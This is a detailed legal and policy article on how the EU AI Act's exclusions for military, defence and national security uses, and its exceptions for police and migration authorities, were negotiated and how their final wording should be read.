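# The European Parliament and the national security, military and policing exemptions in the EU AI Act

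## Two kinds of exemption and the institutions that negotiated them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Union adopted it in 2024. It binds both companies and public bodies, with two kinds of exemption. AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is outside its scope. Police and migration authorities must follow it, but many of its duties are removed or weakened for them. Member state governments wanted both kinds of exemption to be broad. The European Parliament wanted them narrower, but in the 2023 negotiations it conceded much of what it had asked for.

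The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices outright, such as scoring people by their social behaviour and then treating them badly for it. It allows high-risk systems, which can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, under certain conditions. They include many tools for policing, border control, hiring and education. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system or puts it on the market, must test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, also has duties. Lighter transparency duties apply to some other systems so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a machine or looking at a fabricated picture.

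The AI Act is mostly product law, but it also regulates how the police may use AI. Its main legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market. The drafters added the article on personal data to support the rules on live facial recognition by police.

### Scope exclusions and exceptions

People use the word "exemption" for two different legal devices in the Act. A scope exclusion places a use of AI outside the Act, so that none of its bans or duties applies. An exception lifts or softens one ban or duty for certain users, while the rest of the Act still applies.

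Suppose a police force looks for robbery suspects using software that compares faces in recorded video with a database of photographs. The software is a high-risk system, which public-sector users ordinarily have to register in a public EU database. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council's presidency wrote for the last round of talks, describes an exception for police, who would still register their high-risk systems, but with less information and in a secure database closed to the public. The exception covers only registration, so the company selling the software must still test and document it, and officers must still oversee its results.

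Now suppose that the company had built the same software only for an intelligence service, to be used only for national security. The Act would then require no registration, testing, documentation or human oversight, and its bans on certain practices would not apply. Other law would still bind the service, notably the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Exceptions also depend on who uses a system and for what task, whereas the scope exclusion depends only on purpose. In the final text, the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The Act therefore does not cover a private contractor that runs AI solely for an army. It does cover a police force, although the force could claim the exclusion for any national security work it does.

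This makes the exclusion harder to check than an exception. A supervisory authority can ask whether a police force relying on an exception met its conditions, whereas a service relying on the exclusion initially decides for itself that the Act does not apply. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Commission and national authorities are responsible for keeping the exclusion within its limits until a case reaches the courts. They will have no register entry to start from.

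### National security, public security and law enforcement

Because purpose decides whether the Act applies, the Act's scope depends on what counts as national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the Union's two founding treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of the member states. Neither the treaty nor the Act defines the term, and the member states have no common definition.

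The Court of Justice of the European Union defined national security in 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about laws that made telecoms companies retain their customers' data. The Court held that national security means a country's primary interest in keeping the state's essential functions working and protecting society's fundamental interests. It includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself.

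Public security is the protection of people against crime and disorder, and EU law regulates it. The Act covers it through the definition of law enforcement, which includes preventing, investigating, detecting and prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences, and guarding against threats to public security. The Commission's draft limited this definition to the activities of law enforcement authorities. In its amendments of June 2023, the European Parliament added activities carried out on their behalf, so that a police force could not avoid the definition by hiring a company to do the work. Migration and asylum authorities, which decide who may enter or stay, are a separate group, and the Act treats many of their tools as high-risk in their own right.

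The Court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security by their nature, their seriousness and the specific circumstances that make them up. It counts the general and permanent risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, and the risk that somebody will commit serious offences as threats to public security. Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, interprets the case law to mean that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and always there.

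The nature of a threat only partly determines whether it concerns national security or public security. EU legislation on the free flow of non-personal data describes public security in nearly the same terms that the Court used for national security, referring to a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the working of its institutions or the survival of its population. Terrorism and cyberattacks can fall under both headings, and the Union legislates on both. The distinction therefore depends mostly on the seriousness of the threat and on the circumstances, which change.

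A security service might learn of a plot to bomb a particular railway station and run live face-matching on the station's cameras for a week. The threat is grave, specific and close, which points to national security. The police arrest the plotters, and the ministry leaves the system running in case somebody else tries. Eventually the system is guarding against terrorism as a standing risk, which looks like public security, and the Act's restrictions on live identification should then apply. The case law does not say how many weeks that takes. Vogiatzoglou makes the related point that a developer has to know which rules apply before the system goes on sale, when nobody yet knows what threat it will be used against. The line is also harder to draw because intelligence services increasingly work with police forces and private firms, and a single operation can serve both national and public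 security.

The distinction still settles some cases. Systems for catching shoplifters or sorting routine visa applications are not national security systems on any reading of the Court's words. The doubtful cases are in counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and some border surveillance, where governments also have the most reason to want the exclusion.

### The starting positions

The Commission, the Union's executive, writes the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, in which ministers represent the member states, each settle a position on the proposal and must then agree on an identical text. They usually do so in trilogues, closed negotiations that the Commission also attends. The presidency, which passes from one member state to another every six months, negotiates for the Council. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors,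 prepares the Council's decisions and tells the presidency how far it may compromise.

The Parliament had addressed both subjects before these negotiations began, in two non-binding resolutions in 2021. In January it demanded that humans keep meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons and called for a ban on lethal weapons that operate without such control. In October, in a resolution on policing, it asked for a permanent ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces, and for bans on police use of private facial recognition databases and on predictive policing based on behavioural data.

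Two members of the European Parliament led its work on the Act as co-rapporteurs, who draft a committee's report and then negotiate for the Parliament. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats, acted for the internal market committee. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, acted for the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs. They presented a joint draft in April 2022.

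The Council was the first to settle its negotiating position, known as a general approach. Its working party on telecommunications went through the proposal under four successive presidencies. Coreper approved the resulting text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which contains the text, lists among its main elements an explicit exclusion for national security, defence and military purposes, and more flexibility for police in using high-risk systems.

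Parliament adopted its own negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

The table compares the three texts. In it, "remote biometric identification" means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database, live or on recordings.

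| Text | Military | National security | Police | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal (April 2021) | Excluded if the system serves military purposes exclusively | No exclusion | Ban on live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for three objectives | Many tools high-risk, among them checks on whether travel documents are genuine |
| General approach (December 2022) | Excluded, together with defence, whoever carries out the activity | Excluded, whoever carries out the activity | Exceptions to the ban kept; deepfake detection and crime analytics taken off the high-risk list | Document checks taken off the high-risk list; border control areas no longer count as public spaces |
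| Parliament's mandate (June 2023) | Commission's wording kept | No exclusion | Live identification banned without exceptions; identification on recordings only with a judge's authorisation and for a serious crime already committed; bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition | Emotion recognition banned in border management; systems that process data to identify people added to the high-risk list |

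The military exemption caused little dispute because the Parliament accepted the Commission's exclusion. The demands on weapons in the Parliament's January 2021 resolution therefore fell outside the law's scope. Its negotiating mandate did include its October 2021 demands on policing, most of them as outright bans.

The Parliament's position on national security has to be inferred from what it left unamended. Its adopted amendments to Article 2, on scope, skip from paragraph 2 to paragraph 4, so paragraph 3, which contains the military exclusion, stayed as the Commission had written it. Some members had wanted to change it. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists a plenary vote on amendment 792 to that paragraph, but the adopted text does not contain the amendment.

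Article 4(2) of the treaty ranks above any regulation and would have protected the member states' responsibility for national security even without an exclusion in the Act, so the omission should not be read as an attempt to put every intelligence service under the Act. But the treaty and the Court of Justice would then have determined the boundary, and the Court interprets security derogations from EU law strictly. The general approach would have set the boundary in the Act itself, on terms the governments had chosen.

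The Parliament also tried to narrow a scope exclusion that has attracted much less attention. The Commission had exempted foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under police and judicial cooperation agreements with the Union or its member states. In its negotiating mandate, the Parliament kept this exemption only for partners whose data protection the Commission had formally found adequate, or whose agreements with the Union contained adequate safeguards for privacy and fundamental rights.

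### From the mandate to the final vote

The European Parliament's minutes show that, after the vote on 14 June, Tudorache asked for the file to go back to committee so that negotiations could start. They started the same day. *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that Benifei promised the Parliament would "fight to protect our position" against the Council.

At the first trilogue, on 14 June 2023, the institutions did little more than state their priorities. At the second, on 18 July, the negotiators settled some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation. Spain had taken over the Council's presidency by then and hoped to agree on the scope of the Act at the third trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, but those talks ended without a result. At the fourth, in Brussels on 24 October, the negotiators agreed on how to classify systems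 as high-risk, but not on the bans or the rules for police.

By late November 2023, the Council of the European Union listed twelve topics that still needed a political decision. Three of them were the list of banned practices, the exceptions for law enforcement and the exclusion for national security, so nearly everything in the table above, apart from the military column, was still undecided two weeks before the last trilogue. That trilogue, the fifth, began on 6 December and ended with a provisional agreement late on 8 December. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it in May.

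## How military, defence and national security uses were placed outside the Act

The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which began as a single sentence. In April 2021 the Commission proposed that the Act should not apply to AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". This wording covered armies but not intelligence services, which could have relied only on the treaty, by arguing that a particular duty interfered with their government's responsibility for national security.

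### National security enters the text

The Slovenian presidency of the Council added an exclusion for national security in a compromise text of November 2021. Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, traces the idea to the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, a law on the confidentiality of communications. In 2021 the member states tried to insert an almost identical exception there, covering both public bodies and private companies.

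The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that the Slovenian presidency's explanation did not make clear whether the Act would cover a system that a company developed on its own initiative, without a public contract, to sell to armies. ECNL also found it unclear whether "military" activities included those without lethal force, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention.

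The general approach of December 2022 added a purpose to the list of exclusions and also dropped the Commission's word "exclusively". It excluded AI systems insofar as they were sold or used for "activities concerning military, defence or national security". A surveillance operation that served both an intelligence service and a criminal investigation could then have qualified for the exclusion.

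France defended this text hardest. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings that the journalism network Investigate Europe obtained. According to the minutes, France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France. Together the nine countries had more than 40 percent of the Union's population. Four states with more than 35 percent can block a law in the Council, so no presidency could easily have traded the exclusion away against their wishes.

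The exclusion was already in the draft that the ambassadors unanimously approved on the day France spoke, which is why France's representative talked of maintaining it. The minutes do not show that France originated the clause.

### The search for a compromise in late 2023

By October 2023 the Spanish presidency was looking for wording that the Parliament could accept. A note it sent to the ambassadors on 17 October, published by the Council of the European Union, contains two options. The first was a sentence close to the treaty's wording, making the Act "without prejudice to the competences and responsibility of the Member States" in defence and national security, in line with EU law. The second kept the Council's exclusion for defence but took more flexible wording on national security from the Data Act, a new EU law on access to data. The presidency also suggested mentioning the relevant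 case law in the recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, but the final recital on the exclusion does not mention it.

A clause that preserves member states' competence over national security exempts less than one that excludes systems outright. If the Act excludes face-matching software sold only to an intelligence service, the company selling it has no obligations under the Act. If the Act only preserves national competence, the company would have to test and document the software unless the intelligence service's government could show that those duties interfered with its responsibility for national security, and the Court of Justice might disagree with the government.

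On 24 November the presidency told the ambassadors that the Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the general approach's wording. Its new draft, in a note from the Council of the European Union, split the clause in two. Military and defence systems remained outside the Act on the terms of the general approach. For national security and public security, the draft only preserved the member states' competences. Including public security was odd in a concession to the Parliament, because it covers much of the ordinary policing that the Act was meant to regulate.

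During the last trilogue, in December, the Council presented another version, which Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. This version kept the split, removed public security and restored the word "exclusively" for military and defence systems. The clause opened a document headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which otherwise dealt mostly with biometrics and policing. The Council was therefore bargaining over national security and the bans together, as the presidency had proposed in October.

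| Text | Military and defence | National security | Purpose must be exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military systems excluded | Not mentioned | Yes |
| General approach, December 2022 | Excluded | Excluded | No |
| Presidency draft, 24 November 2023 | Excluded | National competence preserved | No |
| Council's offer, December 2023 | Excluded | National competence preserved | Yes, except in the rule on output from abroad |
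| Draft of 21 January 2024 and final text | Excluded | Excluded, and national competence preserved | Yes |

### How national security returned

The first accounts of the 8 December deal match the Council's offer. When the Council announced its agreement with the European Parliament, it said the Act would not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes and should not affect national competences in national security. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported a victory for the Council on security, but it too mentioned only military and defence uses in describing the exemption.

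Six weeks later the exclusion covered all three purposes. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the negotiated text as of 21 January, includes the words "military, defence or national security purposes". That text leaked the next day, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024). On 26 January the presidency of the Council of the European Union, by then Belgian, sent the ambassadors its analysis of the compromise. It wrote that the text "makes it clear that national security is excluded" and that the negotiators had "fine tuned" Article 2(3) to bring it closer to the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

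If the Council's December announcement was accurate, the clause was changed substantially afterwards, from one that preserved a competence to one that excluded a whole class of systems. But the negotiators may already have agreed on the stronger wording in the last hours of the trilogue, in which case the announcement was incomplete. The published drafts and press reports do not show which happened, or who proposed the change.

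National security may have been added to the article to make it match the recital. Officials held technical meetings after the trilogue, which the presidency said were meant to align the recitals with the articles. The recital on this exclusion still had the wording of the Council's mandate, which excluded military, defence and national security purposes, while the article in the December offer excluded only the first two. Adding national security to the article would have removed the mismatch in the governments' favour. No published document confirms that this was the reason.

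The press paid little attention to the change. Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reported in January that delegations had asked about open-source software, exemptions and the date of application, but did not mention national security. When Coreper approved the text on 2 February, a source told Agence Europe there had been few last-minute changes. A parliamentary source who took part in the negotiations later told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exclusion was "one of the toughest and we lost it". It is unclear from the quotation whether the Parliament lost it in December or in January.

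### What the final wording covers

Article 2(3) now has three parts. The first says that the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect the member states' competences over national security. The second excludes AI systems to the extent that somebody sells, supplies or uses them, modified or not, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The third deals with systems abroad whose output is used in the Union.

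The words "where and in so far" attach the exclusion to a particular sale or use, not permanently to a product. The same software can be outside the Act when an army uses it and inside when a city council does. *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a copy of the final text, confirms this. A military system comes under the Act if somebody uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and whoever does so must make sure it complies. A civilian system leaves the Act's scope when an army or an intelligence service uses it for an excluded purpose.

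The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. A company that sells a system for both an excluded purpose and any other purpose must comply with the Act. The recital still begins with the Council's older wording, which lacks "exclusively", but a recital only helps courts to interpret an article and cannot override it. In a joint operation, if one search of camera footage serves both an intelligence inquiry and an ordinary criminal investigation, its purpose is not exclusively national security, so on the plain wording the Act applies.

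The exemption covers systems used "with or without modification", so armies can use a commercial product as sold or adapt it. Under the Act's ordinary rules, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but an army that retrains a commercial system on battlefield images does not, provided that it uses the result only for defence.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, confirm that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, not on who operates it. This answers ECNL's question about companies that develop military systems on their own initiative. If they sell such a system only for military purposes, it is outside the Act, with or without a prior contract. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in a European criminal law journal,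 the Commission also wants the exclusions read narrowly so that they do not undermine the protection the Act is meant to give. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the clause.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" appears in all three parts of Article 2(3), but only the part on national competences requires that a member state has "entrusted" the entity with a task. Read literally, the other two parts would let a private company invoke national security without a mandate from any government. A court might well reject that argument, since national security is by definition a responsibility of states, but the drafters could have ruled it out by repeating "entrusted" in the other two parts.

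The Act normally applies to foreign providers and users if their system's output is used in the Union, so that a company cannot avoid it by running a system abroad and sending only the results to European customers. Article 2(3) makes an exception when the output is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A firm outside Europe can analyse satellite images on its own servers and sell the findings to a European defence ministry without complying with the Act. A lawyer for the European People's Party, the conservative group in the Parliament, gave Maggiore and colleagues the example of France asking China to take satellite pictures and sell it the data. The Council's December offer had limited this exception to military and defence purposes, so it also grew in January, when national security was added.

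### Four hard cases

If a company sells the same face-recognition product to an intelligence service and the police, it has to comply with the Act for the whole product, because the Act covers policing. The police have to comply as deployers, subject to their own exceptions. The intelligence service does not have to comply, although it benefits from the testing and documentation that the Act requires of the company.

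The company can avoid some of this by selling two products. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the company offers a separate version solely to intelligence services, and consistently describes it that way in those documents, the exclusion covers that version even if the underlying code is nearly the same. If the service later lends its version to the police, the recital would require the police to ensure that it complies with the Act, possibly without access to the company's records of how it trained and tested the software. In practice, the police would need the company's help or would have to buy the other version.

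Recital 24 gives humanitarian purposes as an example of a use that brings a military system under the Act. Suppose an army sends its military drones to a flooded region to find missing residents by matching faces seen from the air with a database. Remote biometric identification is high-risk, so the army would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. If the drones only mapped flooded streets, the Act would still apply, but the army would probably have few duties, because most of them apply only to high-risk systems.

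Peacekeeping is harder to place. The drafters justified the defence exclusion partly by citing the Union's common defence policy, and they referred to military AI in general as well as to systems involved in lethal force. This suggests that the exclusion covers an armed peacekeeping mission, which was ECNL's other question. But the treaty chapter on defence policy that the recital cites also lists "humanitarian and rescue tasks" among the missions for which the Union may use military means. A rescue operation under military command could therefore count as defence under the treaty and as a humanitarian purpose under the recital. It is safest to classify a system by the task it performs. Software that protects a convoy from attack serves defence, while software that sets the order in which displaced families receive food serves a humanitarian purpose, even if soldiers operate both.

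Police can claim the national security exclusion, since the type of entity does not matter, but national security must be the exclusive purpose, not just a concern. The recital names law enforcement and public security as purposes that bring a system back under the Act. The exclusion is therefore narrower than Maggiore and colleagues suggest when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations and political protests.

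Police might use live face recognition at a large protest outside a parliament. If they use it to find people who break windows, they are enforcing the criminal law, and the Act's restrictions apply. If they run it for a few hours solely to find members of a group that plans to storm the building and bring down the government, they have a good claim to the exclusion. The claim fails if they look for both groups at once, because the purpose is mixed. It also fails for any later use of the system against ordinary crime, such as searching the same recordings for pickpockets. Enforcement is the weak point, because the police force itself first judges whether the exclusion applies. The journalists' warning is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what police forces might get away with than as an account of what the Act permits.

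*A general-purpose model supplied to an army*

The Act distinguishes an AI system from a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many different systems. Providers of such models have their own duties, which are to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

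Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems". If a company sells a model to businesses and also to an army, the army's targeting or planning system falls outside the Act, but the company still has its duties for the model. This is easy to justify because the model is also on the civilian market.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company builds solely for an army. Read literally, the Act still applies, because the company is supplying a general-purpose model commercially and the exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes does not mention models. The neighbouring exclusion for scientific research supports this reading, because it covers "AI systems and models". Negotiators had added "and models" to it by November 2023, so they knew how to exclude models. However, the reasons in Recital 24 apply as much to military models as to military systems, and it would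 be strange to exclude a weapon's software while requiring a public summary of the data used to train its model. A company supplying an intelligence service could also invoke the part of Article 2(3) that protects national competences, but that part mentions only national security, not defence. An army that trained a model for its own use would be less likely to face these obligations, because it would not be supplying the model commercially.

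## The exceptions for police and migration authorities

The Parliament proposed banning most of the police and migration uses of AI that it was concerned about. The final text bans fewer of them, in narrower terms, and treats most of the rest as high-risk.

### The bargaining over the bans

The Spanish presidency set out its concessions in a Council of the European Union note to the ambassadors on 24 November 2023. According to the note, the member states had "very limited flexibilities" on the bans. The presidency suggested accepting the Parliament's ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage. It would accept only narrower bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing, and it offered to classify the remaining biometric uses that the Parliament wanted to ban as high-risk.

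The note linked the bans to another of the Parliament's demands, the fundamental rights impact assessment. In this assessment, a deployer identifies whom a high-risk system could harm, and how, before first using it. The Council's text did not require one, but the presidency thought a deal was impossible without this duty. It proposed a light version for public bodies and private providers of public services, without the six-week consultation that the Parliament wanted. The final Act contains roughly this version, which applies to the police.

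The Parliament's negotiators went into the last trilogue defending a ban on live identification that some of their colleagues opposed. In June 2023, the European People's Party had tried to restore exceptions to the ban but lost the vote. In November, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relayed a Euractiv report that the Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live identification in return for concessions elsewhere.

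In the table, the Council's column gives its position before the concessions of late 2023.

| Practice | Parliament's mandate | Council | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for police, with exceptions for three aims |
| Identification on recordings | Banned, except with a judge's authorisation and for a serious crime already committed | No ban | High-risk; some police searches need authorisation |
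| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | No ban | Banned in workplaces and education; high-risk elsewhere |
| Biometric categorisation | Banned for sensitive characteristics | No ban | Banned for inferring race, beliefs, union membership or sexuality, with an unclear exception for police |
| Predicting who will offend | Banned if based on profiling, personality, location or past offences | No ban | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality |
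| Indiscriminate scraping of faces | Banned | No ban | Banned, with no exception for police |

### Live identification

In the final text from the Council of the EU, police may use live identification in public spaces only where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
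- finding or identifying somebody suspected of one of 16 listed crimes, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years

The Commission had proposed using all 32 crimes on the European arrest warrant list, with a threshold of three years. The shorter list leaves out fraud, corruption, computer crime, arson and helping people enter a country illegally. It keeps murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime, which vary greatly in seriousness.

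A member state must pass a law before its police can use the technology, and it may permit fewer aims than the Act allows, or none. If such a law exists and police are looking for an abducted child, they must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. They must then ask a judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorise the search for a limited time and place. If they cannot wait, they may start at once and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

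The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. This limits whose pictures they can put in the reference database, but the cameras still have to scan everybody who walks past. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the three exceptions narrow, which is true for police work, but there are larger gaps in whom the ban covers and where it applies.

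The ban covers only law enforcement, whereas the Parliament's version covered everyone. If an immigration office scanned a public square for people who had overstayed their visas, in a country where overstaying is not a crime, the ban would probably not apply. General data protection law would still apply, and it forbids most processing of biometric data. The recitals also exclude prisons and border control areas from the definition of a public space. The general approach had already excluded border areas. Denmark, which has a treaty opt-out, is not bound by the bans as they apply to police work, and Ireland is bound only in part.

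### Searches of recordings

The Act treats identification as live if it happens without significant delay. This includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Act does not say how long a delay must be before a search falls under the far looser rules for recorded material. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing".

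For a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person, police need authorisation beforehand or must request it within 48 hours. It can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Unlike for live identification, the Act does not require the administrative authority to be independent. Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If a camera films a shop robbery, for example, they can run the robber's face through a database, but once they have a name, they need authorisation to search other cameras for that person's movements.

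The Parliament wanted to limit such searches to serious crimes that had already happened, but the Act allows them for any criminal offence or a genuine threat of one. It forbids untargeted searches, so police may identify a demonstrator who threw a stone, but not everyone at the demonstration just to learn who attended. They must record each search in the police file and report yearly on their use of these systems. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone.

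### Emotions, beliefs and predicted crimes

The final Act kept the Parliament's ban on emotion recognition only for workplaces and education. Police may still use software said to detect stress in a suspect's voice, and migration authorities may use it on an asylum seeker, if other law permits. The Act classes the system as high-risk in both cases. It also requires deployers to tell people that such a system is analysing them, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. An official assessing an asylum claim would therefore have to tell the applicant, but an officer investigating a smuggling ring might not have to tell a suspect.

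The ban on biometric categorisation ends with a badly drafted exception. It says the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those last words would exempt the police from the ban altogether. Critics have said that police may now freely sort people by religion or political opinion.

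There are good reasons to read the wording more narrowly. The recital describes the exception as covering the lawful sorting of images by features such as hair or eye colour, which police might find useful. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the treaty article on data protection is the legal basis for the Act's rules on biometric categorisation for law enforcement. If the police were wholly exempt, there would be no such rules. EU data protection law for the police separately allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary, and prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data. It is therefore wrong to say "freely", but a government could rely on the literal wording until a court rejects it.

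The ban on predictive policing covers only software that relies "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Software that rates a teenager's risk of offending from age, neighbourhood and personality alone is illegal. If it also uses verified facts about past offences, it is probably permitted as a high-risk system, even if profiling still contributes most of the score. The ban covers assessments of people, so it does not apply to software that predicts which streets will have burglaries. It also covers only criminal offences, not administrative ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. That matters in migration, where many breaches are administrative. The Act lists assessments of a traveller's risk of irregular migration as high-risk but does not ban them.

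### Exceptions to the high-risk duties

The presidency's November note proposed keeping almost all the Council's exceptions, because police had to be able to "continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". Most of these exceptions are in the final Act.

Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can skip the second check if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A parliament could therefore waive the check for a whole class of cases, such as busy border crossings, but an individual officer could not. The people who lose this protection are among those who most need it, because a wrong match can lead to detention.

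Police and migration authorities register their systems in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can see. The shortened entries omit the summary of the fundamental rights assessment and the description of what data the system uses and how it works. Supervisors can obtain most of this information in other ways, since deployers must send them the results of the assessment, but journalists, defence lawyers and the people affected cannot. The governments' concern about revealing methods to criminals justifies hiding some details, but it hardly justifies hiding the fact that a police force uses a given type of system.

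*Operational data.* When police report a malfunction, or report each year on their use of facial recognition on recordings, they may withhold data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. If police or migration authorities develop a high-risk system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises. The supervisory authority can still demand immediate access or a copy, but only its staff with security clearance may read the documentation.

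In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system before its provider has shown that it meets the Act's requirements. Normally the provider must show this first. The authorities must request permission during or after the use "without undue delay", but the Act sets no limit in hours. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system and discard the results. The Parliament wanted a judge to authorise exceptions made on public security grounds. The presidency said this was unacceptable to the Council and offered instead to restore the Commission's power to review the permissions. The final text gives the Commission that power.

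Providers can test unfinished high-risk systems on the public in real conditions if the people involved consent. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test does not harm the people involved and their data is deleted afterwards. The Council of the European Union had already proposed in October 2023 that policing and migration tests be recorded in the closed part of the database.

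*Large EU databases.* The EU runs several databases for policing and migration, including the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. AI components that go into service in these databases before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act, though its bans already apply to the databases. Some accounts mistakenly give the deadline as 2031, which is the year set for the Commission's review of how the Act is enforced.

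### Objections and replies

Amnesty International, which had campaigned for a complete ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, argued that the December deal in effect approved the practice. The deal did not do so legally, because live identification still needs a national law, and member states can make stricter rules for both live and recorded searches. But Amnesty has a point politically, since a government that wants such a law can now say that the Union has judged this use acceptable.

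Before the deal, CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation in Brussels, warned that police facial recognition would "become the rule and not the exception" unless the Parliament resisted, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. The final conditions make this unlikely for live identification, but it is quite possible for recordings, since any offence can justify a search and the first search needs no authorisation.

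The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which campaigns against the surveillance of migrants, objects that the Act gives migrants a separate and weaker set of protections. The text largely supports this objection. The Act allows emotion recognition at the border but not at work, and it omits the Parliament's proposal to list forecasts of migration movements as high-risk. Campaigners had feared that authorities would use such forecasts to stop people before they could claim asylum. The Parliament did succeed in adding systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control to the high-risk list, except for checks of travel documents. The Act also lists tools for assessing asylum and visa applications.

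Statewatch, which monitors policing and border policy in Europe, has objected mainly to secrecy. The governments' case is weakest on this point. Police need to act quickly and protect investigations, and the urgency procedures and the rules on operational data serve those needs. But the closed register also hides routine systems that are not used in emergencies or secret investigations.

### The 2026 amendments

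The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Parliament approved in June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in policing and migration from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reason was that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The delay covers the fundamental rights impact assessment, the two-person check and the authorisation of searches on recordings. It does not affect the bans on live identification, categorisation and predictive policing, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Police should still have to complete an impact assessment to use live identification, because the Act's ban itself sets that condition.

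A high-risk system intended for public authorities that is on the market before the duties begin need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. The amendment keeps this deadline but gives authorities 16 more months to acquire systems that qualify. It also clarifies that later copies of the same model qualify. A police force could therefore buy face-search software in 2028 that the provider first sold in 2027, and use it for two years without the Act's authorisation procedure, though data protection law would still apply.

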